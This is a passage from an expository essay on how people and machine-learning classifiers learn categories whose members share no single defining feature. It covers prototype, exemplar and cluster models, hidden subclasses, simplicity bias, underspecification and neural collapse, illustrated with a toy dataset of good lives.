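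Very few attributes belonged to all 20 items. Four categories had one such attribute and two had none. In three of the four, the attribute was also true of many things outside the category, as "you eat it" is for fruit. The scores nevertheless matched people's sense of which items were good examples. Other people had rated how well each item fitted their idea or image of the category, and the rank correlation between these ratings and the scores ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists are in the same order.)

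The results also suggest why people expect words to have definitions. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. For fruit the numbers were 16 and 0. When Rosch and Mervis described their findings, listeners generally insisted that the members of each category must share many attributes, even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis think that people who hear "fruit" call to mind the best examples, which do have a lot in common. Someone who thinks about well-being by picturing a few contented lives could make the same mistake and define it as contentment.

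Typical members of a category also resemble members of neighbouring categories less than atypical members do. Rosch and Mervis collected attributes for 15 pictures of chairs and counted how many also applied to sofas, stools or cushions. The more typical the chair, the fewer attributes it shared (a correlation of −0.67). For cars, compared with trucks, buses and motorcycles, the correlation was −0.86.

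These are correlations in categories that people already knew, so Rosch and Mervis invented categories of letter strings to test whether resemblance makes an item typical. One category consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. Each string shares four letters with the next, but the first and last share none, as in the chain from ABCD to EFGH in the first section. Students saw the letters of each string in a scrambled order, which hid the pattern, and learned to tell these strings from a second set with entirely different letters. On average they made 2.8 errors on each of the two middle strings and 5.5 on each of the two end strings. Even after learning the whole set, they took 560 milliseconds to classify a middle string and 692 to classify an end one. They also judged the middle strings the most typical. In a control set, where every string had the same family resemblance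 score, Rosch and Mervis found no significant differences.

### Averages and stored examples

Rosch and Mervis were describing how categories are structured, and did not propose a model of how people learn them. Most such models rely on similarity. Griffiths, Canini and colleagues (2007), in *Unifying Rational Models of Categorization via the Hierarchical Dirichlet Process*, set out the form that the main ones have in common. The learner works out how similar a new case *x* is to each category, and answers "good" with probability

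*P*(good) = *S*(good) / [*S*(good) + *S*(not good)]

where *S*(good) is the similarity of *x* to the category "good". A full model also multiplies each similarity by a bias, which allows for a learner who is readier to give one label than the other.

The models differ in how they calculate *S*. A *prototype model* stores one point *p* for each category, usually the average of its examples, and compares the new case with that:

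*S*(good) = *s*(*x*, *p*)

An *exemplar model* stores every example *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ and adds up the similarities:

*S*(good) = *s*(*x*, *e*₁) + *s*(*x*, *e*₂) + … + *s*(*x*, *e*ₙ)

The early evidence seemed to favour prototypes. In a typical experiment, people learned to sort dot patterns made by distorting a few original patterns. They had never seen the originals, but when tested they classified them about as well as the patterns they had studied. Some days later they had forgotten a good deal about the studied patterns and much less about the originals. It was natural to conclude that they had formed an average of the examples and kept it as their memory of the examples faded.

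Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, pointed out that someone who stores only examples would also classify the original pattern well, even without having studied it. The original lies close to many of its distortions, so its summed similarity to them is high. Forgetting makes stored examples harder to tell apart, which hurts classification of the studied patterns most because people can no longer match each one to its own memory.

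Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model, the *context model*, calculates how similar two things are by multiplying together one number for each dimension. The number is 1 if they match on that dimension and between 0 and 1 if they differ. A single large difference can therefore outweigh any number of matches. A mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but nobody mistakes it for one, because it isn't alive. Multiplication also gives more weight to the stored examples closest to a new case. If every mismatch contributes 0.3, a case that differs from one stored example on one dimension and from another on three has a summed similarity of 0.3 + 0.027 = 0.327. If it differed from both on two dimensions, the sum would be only 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, although the average number of differences is the same.

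This gave Medin and Schaffer a way to test the two kinds of model against each other. They showed 32 people nine cards with shapes on them. The shapes varied in colour, form, size and number, with two values of each, which we can write as 1 and 0:

| Category | Cards |
|---|---|
| A | 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111 |
| B | 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000 |

No value appears on every card in category A, and the most typical possible member is 1111. The card 1110 differs from 1111 in one value and 1010 differs in two, so a prototype model predicts that people will find 1110 easier. But 1010 is one value away from two other cards in A (1110 and 1011) and from none in the other category, while 1110 is one value away from one other card in A and two in the other category. If every mismatch again contributes a factor of 0.3, the context model gives 1010 a probability of 0.85 of being in A, and 1110 only 0.71.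 While learning, people made an average of 3.3 errors on 1010 and 4.9 on 1110, as the context model predicts. In a test after training, they also rated 1010 more confidently as an A, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, used a version of the model that also handles continuous dimensions, the *generalized context model*. It treats cases as points in a space and makes similarity fall off exponentially with the distance *d* between them:

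*s* = exp(−*d*)

For dimensions that people see as separate, such as size and colour, *d* is usually the city-block distance, the sum of the differences on each dimension. For dimensions that people see as a whole, it is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so using city-block distance reproduces Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule.

Nosofsky applied the model to an experiment in which participants had learned to assign descriptions of imaginary people to two clubs. When tested, participants were most confident about the club membership of two typical descriptions they had never seen, but the descriptions they most confidently remembered seeing were ones that had come up often in training. Nosofsky assumed that people store only examples, whereas other psychologists had concluded that they also store something more abstract. On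 his account, people classify a description by comparing its similarity to one club's examples with its similarity to the other's, and they decide whether they have seen it before by its total similarity to all the stored examples. With one adjustable number, the model put the descriptions in nearly the same order as participants had, with rank correlations of 0.95 for classification and 0.94 for recognition.

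### Two learners that agree on every label

We give the lives in our table to a prototype learner and an exemplar learner. Both compute similarity as exp(−distance), using Euclidean distance, and calculate the score for "good" by dividing the similarity to good by the total similarity. The three groups are the same size, so one life can represent each group.

The prototype learner averages the good lives at (4,0) and (0,4) and stores the point (2,2). For "not good" it stores (0,0). The new life at (2,2) is at distance 0 from the good prototype and 2.83 from the other, so its similarities are 1 and 0.059, and it scores 1/1.059 = 0.94. The contented life at (4,0) is 2.83 from the good prototype and 4 from the other, so its similarities are 0.059 and 0.018, and it scores 0.76.

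The exemplar learner stores each good life separately. The life at (2,2) is 2.83 away from each of them and from the life with neither, at (0,0). Its total similarity to the good lives is therefore twice its similarity to the life that is not good, so it scores 2/3, or 0.67. The life at (4,0) matches a stored good life exactly, which gives it a similarity of 1, and the distant accomplished life adds 0.003. Its similarity to the life with neither is 0.018, so it scores 0.98.

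| Life | Label | Prototype learner | Exemplar learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | good | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| (0,4) | good | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| (0,0) | not good | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| (2,2) | none | 0.94 | 0.67 |

If a score above one half counts as "good", both learners reproduce every label, but they rank the new life and the contented life in opposite orders. The prototype learner's best example of a good life is one that nobody in the data has led, because it averages two groups that have little in common. The exemplar learner gives that life only a middling score because it isn't very similar to anything the rater called good. The learners differ in the same way as the two raters in the first section, but their difference comes from how they store the examples, since neither has a rule about balance.

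The result also depends on the measure of distance. Contentment and achievement are arguably separate dimensions, which favors city-block distance. By that measure, the contented life is 4 away from both prototypes, so the prototype learner scores it at exactly 0.5 and can't classify it. The exemplar learner's scores stay at 0.67 and 0.98.

### Clusters

A learner can also store something between one average and every example. It can divide the good examples into *K* clusters, store the average *p*ₖ of each, and add up the similarities:

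*S*(good) = *s*(*x*, *p*₁) + *s*(*x*, *p*₂) + … + *s*(*x*, *p*ₖ)

With one cluster per category this is the prototype model, and with one cluster per example it is the exemplar model. Griffiths and colleagues give a statistical reason why a learner might want to choose the number of clusters. A prototype model assumes that the cases in a category have a simple distribution around one centre, and estimates where that centre is. An exemplar model assumes almost nothing about the distribution and builds it up from the examples, so it is more flexible but needs more data. Which is better depends on the category and on how many examples the learner has seen. In our example, two clusters are enough to give exactly the exemplar learner's scores, because all the contented lives are at one point and all the accomplished lives are at another. The number of clusters therefore determines whether the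 life at (2,2) ranks above or below the life at (4,0).

A learner that stores several clusters for one label is using a *mixture model*. Such a model need not settle how many clusters there should be. In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson proposed one, the rational model, in which the learner estimates the number from the data. Suppose the learner has seen *n* cases. Before looking at the features of the next one, it gives these probabilities:

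- joins an existing cluster with *M* members: *M*/(*n* + *α*)
- starts a new cluster: *α*/(*n* + *α*)

The learner then multiplies each probability by how likely the case's features are under that option. The number *α* sets how readily the learner starts new clusters. If *α* is 1 and the learner has put ten contented lives in a single cluster, the next life has a probability of 10/11 of joining them and 1/11 of starting a new cluster. If the next life is an accomplished one, it will probably start a new cluster if its features are more than ten times as likely under a new cluster as under the old one. The learner therefore uses few clusters unless the evidence supports more, and a new case is more likely to join a large cluster than a small one if its features fit both equally well.

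Anderson's model treats the label as one more feature of a case, so different categories draw on the same clusters. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* proves that Medin and Schaffer's model is a special case of Anderson's, in which every example has its own cluster. Statisticians had independently developed the same rule for forming clusters, which they call a *Dirichlet process*. Griffiths and colleagues used this connection to build a more general model, with a separate Dirichlet process for each category and a second level that allows categories to share clusters. If categories don't share clusters, the model becomes a prototype model as *α* approaches 0 and an exemplar model as *α* grows without limit. In between, each category gets as many clusters as its examples justify.

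SUSTAIN, a model that Bradley Love, Medin and Todd Gureckis published in 2004, starts with one cluster and adds another whenever the nearest cluster predicts the wrong label for a case. The new cluster starts at that case. A learner of this kind can form different clusters depending on the order of the examples. Suppose it has already seen a contented life, at (4,0), and a life with neither good, at (0,0). An accomplished life at (0,4) is 4 away from the life with neither and 5.7 away from the contented one, so the learner wrongly predicts "not good" and starts a second cluster for good lives. But suppose it first sees a long run of alternating contented and accomplished lives, all labelled good. It predicts each label correctly, and a single cluster can settle near (2,2). When a life with neither finally appears, that life gets its own cluster. An accomplished life is still closer to the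 middle cluster, so the learner keeps predicting correctly and never separates the two senses of "good".

### Evidence from experiments

In 1998 the psychologists J. David Smith and John Paul Minda argued that people switch from one kind of storage to another as they learn. As Griffiths and colleagues describe the experiment, 16 people learned to sort six-letter nonsense words into two categories. Each position in a word had two possible letters, so we can write the words as strings of 0s and 1s. Category A contained 000000, five words that differed from it in one letter, and an exception, 111101, which looked far more like a member of category B. Category B was built the same way around 111111, with 000100 as its exception. People went through the 14 words 40 times and learned after each answer whether they were right.

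At first, learners put the exceptions in the wrong category, as someone who had stored one average per category would, but later they got them right. A prototype model fitted their answers better for roughly the first 16 rounds, and an exemplar model fitted better after that. Griffiths and colleagues fitted their own model to the same answers. From about round 16, it fitted at least as well as the better of the other two, and it was the only model that reproduced the change in how people treated the exceptions. It began with one cluster per category and later used two, one for the ordinary words and one for the exception.

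This gives some support to the idea that people can discover a second sense within one label, but the test is fairly weak. The second cluster had only one member, so people may simply have memorized an awkward word. Learning that accomplished lives are good in their own way would mean recognizing new accomplished lives, and the experiment didn't test the equivalent ability because it included no new words of the exceptional kind.

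A similar worry applies to much of the evidence for exemplar models. Many of the experiments used hard-to-distinguish categories with only about four items each. Medin and Schaffer's two categories had five items and four. When there are so few items and the category averages are of little help, memorizing the items is a sensible strategy, so the results may not show how people learn larger categories. Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel, in *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, moved closer to ordinary conditions by teaching beginners to sort pictures of rocks into geologists' categories. They varied which examples people trained on, then tested them on new pictures. An exemplar model with few adjustable parameters fit the results well overall, so its success isn't limited to small sets of invented shapes.

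People seem able to remember a good deal about individual examples, and a single average often seems too crude to explain how they categorize. It is hard to tell from their answers whether they store the examples themselves or form many small clusters, because the two accounts can make nearly identical predictions. None of these experiments involved a value word.

### Sorting without labels

In all these experiments, people learned categories that someone else had defined. *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction* (Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson, 1987) tested whether people would form family resemblance categories on their own. Students had to divide ten cartoon animals into two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural. The animals varied in head shape, number of legs, body markings and tail length. Two of them, coded 1111 and 0000, differed in all four features,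 and each of the other eight differed from one of these two in a single feature. Dividing the animals by overall resemblance would have put 1111 and 0000 in separate groups, each with the four animals most like it.

Everyone sorted the animals by one feature, such as the number of legs, and ignored the rest. In follow-up experiments, Medin and colleagues added more features, gave each animal small peculiarities of its own, and asked people to use all the features. They told others that the animals belonged to two genetically related groups, and in one version pointed out the best example of each. Of the 102 people who sorted drawings in these experiments, 100 still used a single feature. Medin and colleagues then gave each feature three values, so that no feature would divide the animals in half. Of 41 people, 14 still sorted by one feature, some by looking for tiny differences between tails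 of medium length. Eight produced the family resemblance groups, but only one of them described a method involving overall resemblance. Ahn and Medin (1989), in *A Two-stage Categorization Model of Family Resemblance Sorting*, proposed that people first look for a defining feature and use it to form initial groups, then place the leftover items by their similarity to those groups.

People sorted by several features when they could see why the features went together. In one experiment, the items were descriptions of imaginary diseases, with five symptoms each. Two pairs of symptoms were perfectly correlated, but only one pair had an obvious explanation, such as earache and dizziness, which could both come from an ear infection. Of 38 people, 21 sorted by the pair with the obvious explanation, 7 by the other pair and 4 by a single symptom. In another experiment, the items were descriptions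 of women with four personality traits each. When the traits all related to introversion or extroversion and each woman was described in different words, over 70% of people produced the family resemblance groups. When the descriptions reused the same few trait words, a quarter of people did.

People therefore seem to look for an explanation of why a cluster's features occur together, much as Boyd thinks scientists should, and to sort by one feature when they can't find one. The explanation doesn't have to be correct for people to use it. In an earlier experiment, one student produced a family resemblance grouping by dividing descriptions of women into loving housewives and working women. Several others grouped the descriptions by how likeable they found the women. So if people sort the senses of a value word by the explanation that best connects them, they may sort by a stereotype or by approval.

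These results suggest that someone asked to divide lives into good and bad without any examples may well choose one feature and apply it consistently, while another person may choose a different one. In one of the experiments with animals, ten people sorted by head shape, three by markings, three by whether the animal smiled, two by antennae and one by tail length. Pooling judgments like these under two labels could produce what looks like a family resemblance category, even though each person used a simple definition.

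### Averages and ideals

The models above place the centre of a category somewhere among its examples, but for some categories the best example is at an extreme. Barsalou (1985), in *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure*, compared ordinary categories, such as fruit, with *goal-derived* categories, which people form for a purpose. A standard example is food to eat on a diet, where the ideal food has no calories. Hardly any foods reach that ideal, but the closer a food comes to it, the better an example it is.

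In Barsalou's first experiment, an item's similarity to the other members of its category predicted how typical people thought it was in ordinary categories, as Rosch and Mervis had found, but not in goal-derived categories. Closeness to an ideal predicted typicality in both kinds of category, as did people's estimates of how often they came across the item as a member of the category. In a second experiment, Barsalou found that averages and ideals both influence typicality, and that which one matters for a given category can change with the context.

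Value words look more like "diet food" than like "fruit" in this respect, since people use them largely to choose, advise and criticize. Barsalou didn't test them, but later work on other words points the same way. The philosopher Joshua Knobe and the psychologists Sandeep Prasada and George Newman studied what they call *dual character concepts*, such as "scientist". If someone runs experiments and publishes papers but doesn't care whether the results are true, people are willing to say that she is a scientist in one sense, but that in another sense she isn't a true scientist. Someone with no laboratory or degree who pursues the truth by careful observation can be a true scientist in the second sense. By contrast, it is odd to say that somebody is technically your second cousin but not a true second cousin. Knobe, Prasada and Newman conclude that a dual character concept has two standards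 for membership, one based on concrete features and the other on the values those features serve.

Such a concept can look like an ordinary family resemblance to a learner who sees only labels. Most people who do research in laboratories also care about the truth to some degree, so the two standards usually give the same label. When they don't, raters may answer differently depending on which sense they had in mind, and the same rater may give both answers.

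Ideals affect even words that seem purely statistical. Adam Bear and Knobe asked people to estimate the average, ideal and normal values of everyday quantities, such as the number of hours of television a person watches in a day. The value people considered normal tended to lie between the average and the ideal. A learner that averaged examples labelled "normal" would therefore recover a blend of how people behave and how they think people should behave.

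For "a life that goes well", the ideal might be a life with plenty of both goods, at (4,4). Measured by distance from that point, the life at (2,2) is better than the contented life at (4,0), because it is 2.83 away rather than 4. The prototype learner ranks these two lives in the same order, but it measures distance from the average good life instead. The life at (4,4) is exactly as far from that average as the life at (4,0), so the prototype learner treats it as no better an example of the category than a life of contentment without achievement, even though it may be the best life of all.

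Rosch and Mervis warned their participants that how typical an example is differs from how much they like it. A person might prefer to own a Pekinese, for instance, and still recognize that a retriever is a doggier dog. These judgments are easy to separate for "dog" but harder for "good", because "how good an example is this?" sounds almost the same as "how good is this?" A score such as 0.94 is relevant only to the first question, because it measures how confidently the learner would apply the label. Treating it as a measure of how well the life goes assumes that the most typical good lives are also the best ones.

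A learner can calculate an average from labelled examples, but usually not an ideal. Someone who knows the purpose of a diet can work out that the ideal diet food has zero calories, even if every food she has seen has some. Our table doesn't include the purpose of a good life or any life with both goods, so a learner can't tell from it whether (4,4) is the ideal or whether that much striving would spoil the contentment.

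## What does a classifier learn when one label covers several clusters?

Most classifiers today compute a score from the features of a case rather than storing an average or a list of examples. Training adjusts the scoring formula until it reproduces the labels. Any boundary that separates the good cases from the rest reproduces the labels equally well, whether or not it follows the clusters inside each class.

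A linear learner can only multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. From our table of lives it could learn this formula:

score = *x* + *y* − 2

A positive score means "good". The contented and accomplished lives both score 2 and the life with neither scores −2, so the scores match every label. The life at (2,2) also scores 2, which ties it with the contented life at (4,0). The prototype learner ranked it above the contented life and the exemplar learner ranked it below, so the same labels produced three different rankings.

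Ordinary training would also approach this formula, apart from its scale. The line where the score is zero lies as far as possible from the lives on either side. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent, the standard training method, gradually turns a linear classifier towards the line with the widest gap.

The learner has acquired a concept of total good, in which a unit of achievement makes up for a missing unit of contentment. The rater may have had two separate reasons for calling lives good and no view about how to trade one against the other. The labels are still consistent with the learner's concept, because adding the two features together happens to separate the classes.

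### When the boundary depends on the clusters

Suppose the rater also labels the life at (4,4) "not good", because so much striving has worn the person out. A straight line can no longer separate the two classes, since the good lives lie at two opposite corners of a square and the others at the remaining two. To fit the labels, a learner has to treat the contented and accomplished lives differently. So whether a classifier needs to learn about clusters depends on where they lie relative to the other class.

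In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on specific labels helps a classifier learn coarse ones. They used photographs of cats, dogs, cars and trucks, and trained some small neural networks on two coarse labels and others on all four specific labels. To compare the two groups, they summed the second group's probabilities for the specific labels within each coarse class. The specific labels never helped when the coarse classes were animals and vehicles, but they consistently helped when one class contained cats and trucks and the other contained dogs and cars. Pirovano and colleagues call the difference *boundary redundancy*. A network can separate animals from vehicles by detecting paws or wheels, so the boundary between cats and dogs is redundant. If cats and dogs belong to opposite classes, the network must learn that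 boundary.

Between these extremes, specific labels helped when examples were scarce relative to the number of parameters in the network, and did harm when examples were plentiful. Pirovano and colleagues found no general way to measure redundancy, but a useful sign of it is that a linear classifier already does well on the coarse task. By that standard, our original table is highly redundant. Labelling the good lives "contented" or "accomplished" would probably not make a learner better at predicting "good", but it would force the learner to tell the two apart, which is useful for other reasons.

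### Rare clusters

Small clusters can also be harder to classify correctly. Programs that learn rules often express a concept as a disjunction, such as "a life is good if it meets this condition, or that one, or a third." Each condition is a *disjunct*, and a small disjunct covers only a few training examples. *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts* (Holte, Acker and Porter, 1989) drew attention to how often small disjuncts misclassify cases. In an example from the research summary *Small Disjuncts*, which uses a standard dataset of votes, the smallest disjuncts accounted for a fifth of the correct answers on test cases but more than 90% of the errors.

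One reason is that three or four examples are little evidence about which of their features matter. Another is that training usually aims at average accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 good lives and 1,000 that are not good, and only 50 of the good ones are accomplished rather than contented. A learner that looks only for contentment gets 97.5% of the labels right but mislabels every accomplished life.

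Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied what happens when a class contains a *hidden subclass*, a distinct group of cases that the labels do not mark. One example is a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. Doctors insert this tube to treat a collapsed lung, so a patient who has one is usually already out of danger. The tube is also easy to see in an X-ray. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed-lung cases had a drain.

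The table compares performance on the whole class with performance on some of its subclasses. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Measure | Whole class | Subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | with drain 0.94; without drain 0.77 |
| Hip fracture | share detected | 98.1% | subtle fractures 90.0% |
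| Abnormal limb X-ray | AUC | 0.91 | metal hardware 0.98; degenerative disease 0.76 |

The network is much worse at finding untreated patients with collapsed lungs, who are the ones in danger, than the whole-class figure would lead a hospital to believe. Rarity is not the only cause of such gaps. On the limb X-rays, the classifier did worst on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43% of the abnormal cases, and best on metal hardware, which made up 11%. Joint disease is harder to see in an X-ray than hardware, and the original labels had marked only 60% of its cases as abnormal.

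One remedy is to label the subclasses in the test set, which requires someone to think of them first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find them automatically, by clustering the cases in a class by the network's internal values and comparing the clusters' error rates. For collapsed lungs, 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. The method found almost nothing for the limb X-rays.

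### Simple features

If several features predict the label, a neural network tends to use the simplest. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling swans from bears. A rule about colour is simple and gets most pictures right, but it fails on polar bears. A rule about shape is more complicated but gets nearly all the pictures right. The paper measures a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary that a learner needs if it uses only that feature, with one straight cut being the simplest case.

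In their best-known experiment, Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a photograph in each image. One class always paired a zero with a car and the other paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. They trained four standard image networks, which all reached 100% accuracy. Randomly swapping the photographs between images did not change the networks' answers, but swapping the digits reduced accuracy to chance. The photographs were not too hard to learn, since one of the networks reached 95.4% when it had only the photographs to learn from.

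In a further experiment with artificial data, one simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and several complicated ones predicted it perfectly. The networks used only the simple feature and stayed at about 95% accuracy, although they reached 100% when Shah and colleagues removed that feature.

These datasets were specially constructed. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature, so researchers study the bias in settings where they can choose the features themselves. More recently, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digits and photographs. It treated a network's top-ranked components as its most important features and found that networks could use the photographs after all.

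Evidence from more realistic data also suggests that the bias is often less extreme. Engineers can train a network, then replace its last layer with one trained on new examples in which the rare groups are better represented. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, explain that this works only because the earlier layers have learned both the easy feature and the one that matters, while the original last layer relies too heavily on the easy one. A classifier can therefore represent a distinction internally even when its answers don't reflect it.

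More data can also help, at least under some conditions. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as compression. The learner tries to minimize the total number of bits needed to describe its rule and correct the labels that the rule gets wrong. Suppose a simple rule takes 10 bits to describe and is wrong 5% of the time, while a complicated rule takes 500 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the simple rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the complicated rule has the lower total after roughly 1,700 examples. Marty and colleagues predict that learners will switch rules in this way as the dataset grows, and found that neural networks followed the predicted sequence on a partly artificial benchmark.

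By the same reasoning, more data won't help if the simple rule classifies all of it correctly. In the images of digits and photographs, the digit always predicts the label correctly, so the complicated rule never fits the data better to make up for its extra complexity. The linear formula also fits every label in our table of lives, and another million contented, accomplished and empty lives would give a learner no reason to replace it.

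*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites a large body of work that attributes neural networks' ability to generalize to their preference for simple rules. But this preference can be harmful even when the groups are the same size and there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that a network can do worse on a group merely because that group's cases are more complex for the network. If one sense of a value word is easier to detect than another, a classifier may do worse on the harder sense even with equal numbers of examples.

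The bias also persists in the Transformer, the type of network that underlies language models. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes recent work on artificial logical tasks in which the bias was so strong that researchers could construct noisy datasets the network failed to learn from.

### Equal test scores

Suppose a slightly more flexible learner can also multiply contentment by achievement:

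score = *x* + *y* − 2 + *cxy*

Every life in the table has a zero for at least one of the two goods, so the new term is always zero and any value of *c* fits the labels equally well. A life at (2,2), however, scores 2 + 4*c*. If *c* is 1, it scores 6, well above the contented life, which matches one rater's view. If *c* is −1, it scores −2 and is not good at all, which matches the view of the other rater, who agreed with the first about every life in the table.

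Gradient descent changes each number in the formula according to how much the errors depend on it. Here the errors do not depend on *c*, so *c* keeps its starting value, usually a small random number. A test on more lives of the same three kinds would not reveal the difference between one value of *c* and another.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many different classifiers that do equally well on test cases from the same source as the training data. The researchers looked for this in working systems by training the same network repeatedly and changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines the starting values and other chance details.

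In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would be most accurate on the pixelated ones. Even on the ordinary images, two copies typically gave different answers for 16% of the pictures.

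D'Amour and colleagues also studied BERT, an early language model. They trained it from scratch five times and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 versions did about equally well on the standard test but differed a great deal in how far they relied on gender stereotypes, for example by rating "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. More accurate versions were only slightly more likely to have strong associations, so the task did not require them.

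Underspecification differs from the case of the chest drains, where the training data favoured a misleading feature and every copy of the network would tend to learn it. Here the data favours neither answer. A developer could train two classifiers of "good" on the same labels, see both pass the same test, and release either one without knowing that they disagree about balanced lives. A learner with a strong preference for simple rules would at least be predictable, since it would set *c* to zero and call the two lives equal, but the rater's labels would not support that answer.

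### Neural collapse

A neural network classifier transforms each case, layer by layer, into a long list of internal numbers, and its last layer draws a straight boundary through the space of those lists. Two senses of a word might remain separate in that space even if they get the same label.

One finding suggests that they would not. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues reported that if training continues long after a network has fitted every label, the internal lists for all the cases in a class shrink towards a single point. They called this *neural collapse*. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) gives the usual definition. If *z*ᵢ is the list for training case *i*, and *μ* is the average list for its class, then at full collapse

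*z*ᵢ = *μ* for every case in the class

The class averages also spread out as evenly as possible, and the network assigns each case to the nearest one. It is then a prototype learner, but in a space it has learned. In our example, contented and accomplished lives would end up at the same point, so the network's internal numbers would no longer distinguish them. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the result as suppressing all information about a case except its class.

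Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether a network loses the distinctions between categories that share a label. They merged ten categories of photographs into five pairs, so that, for example, airplanes shared one label with dogs and cats shared another with ships. They then trained a network on the five merged labels until its internal representations had collapsed into five tight groups by the standard measure. Each group still contained two smaller clusters, one for each original category, even after 1,000 passes through the data.

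To find out how much information remained, Yang and colleagues used a clustering program to split each of the five groups in two, then trained a linear classifier to predict the resulting ten clusters. The classifier sorted new photographs into the original categories with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The researchers did help by specifying that each group contained two clusters and by choosing the best match between clusters and categories.

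Whether a classifier separates the subclasses under one label depends on how different they are. Airplanes and dogs have little in common. When Yang and colleagues used natural groupings instead, such as types of vehicle, buses remained separate from bicycles, but bicycles overlapped with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters. Separation also depends on the type of network. Two common designs kept the subclasses separate, but a third, VGG, did not.

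These results are encouraging for a word whose senses are as far apart as contentment and achievement, provided that the network represents descriptions of the two kinds of life differently. They are less encouraging when there is no clear boundary between the senses, as is the case for most family-resemblance concepts.

Later work has cast doubt on how often collapse happens in practice. Hill and colleagues measured it on two image datasets and two text datasets, all standard, and found no strong evidence of it even after training for more than three times the usual length. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained on images from 952,000 biological categories. It found that the model still represented differences between members of a species, along different directions in its internal space from the differences between species. *Neural Collapse by Design* also notes that standard training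 does not enforce collapse.

The structure in a network also depends on how long it has trained. Yang and colleagues saw the ten original categories emerge early, before training on the five merged labels began to draw them together. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, studied networks trained on specific labels, such as dog breeds, which learned to separate broad groups like animals and artifacts before the specific classes. At the very end of training, the last layers lost the information that two breeds are more alike than a breed and a truck. In both studies, long training weakened structure that was not in the labels, although Yang and colleagues could still find the original categories at the end. The senses of a value word may therefore be easier to recover from a network before training has finished.

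### Finding hidden subclasses

If the subclasses survive inside a network, a developer may be able to find them and train a better classifier. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, built a method for this called GEORGE. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the coarse labels.
2. Take the internal numbers from its second-to-last layer for every training case and compress them to a few dimensions.
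3. Within each class, group the cases into clusters. The program chooses the number of clusters by checking how much closer cases lie to their own cluster than to the next one, then splits these further to catch small groups and discards splits that look spurious.
4. Train a new classifier to minimize the average error on whichever cluster currently has the highest, and keep the version that does best on its worst cluster in a separate set of validation cases.

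The last step replaces the usual goal of average accuracy, which a learner can score well on while doing badly on a rare group. Step 3 should work because a network gives the same answer to cases with the same internal numbers. If it does much worse on one subclass than on another with the same label, their internal numbers must differ, so there is a difference for a clustering program to detect.

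Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on image tasks with known subclasses. The table gives accuracy on the worst subclass.

| Task | Difficult cases | Ordinary training | GEORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | birds on the unusual background | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| Digit below 5, or 5 and above | the digit 8, made rare on purpose | 93.9% | 95.7% |
| Blond or not blond | blond men | 40.3% | 53.7% |

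Overall accuracy on the birds and the faces fell by one to two percentage points. On a fourth task, telling malignant from benign skin lesions, GEORGE did not really improve the classifier, but in 70% of the runs its clusters separated out a group of benign lesions, most of which had needed a biopsy to diagnose. Nobody had given the program that distinction.

The clusters often mixed subclasses. In the cluster that best matched blond men, only 14% of the faces belonged to blond men. A classifier trained with the true subclass labels reached 89.3% accuracy on blond men, compared with 53.7% for GEORGE. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered the representations from a large network pretrained on general images, GEORGE's accuracy rose to 87.3%. But on the other tasks, these representations worked less well than those from the network trained for the task, and GEORGE has no automatic way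 to choose between them.

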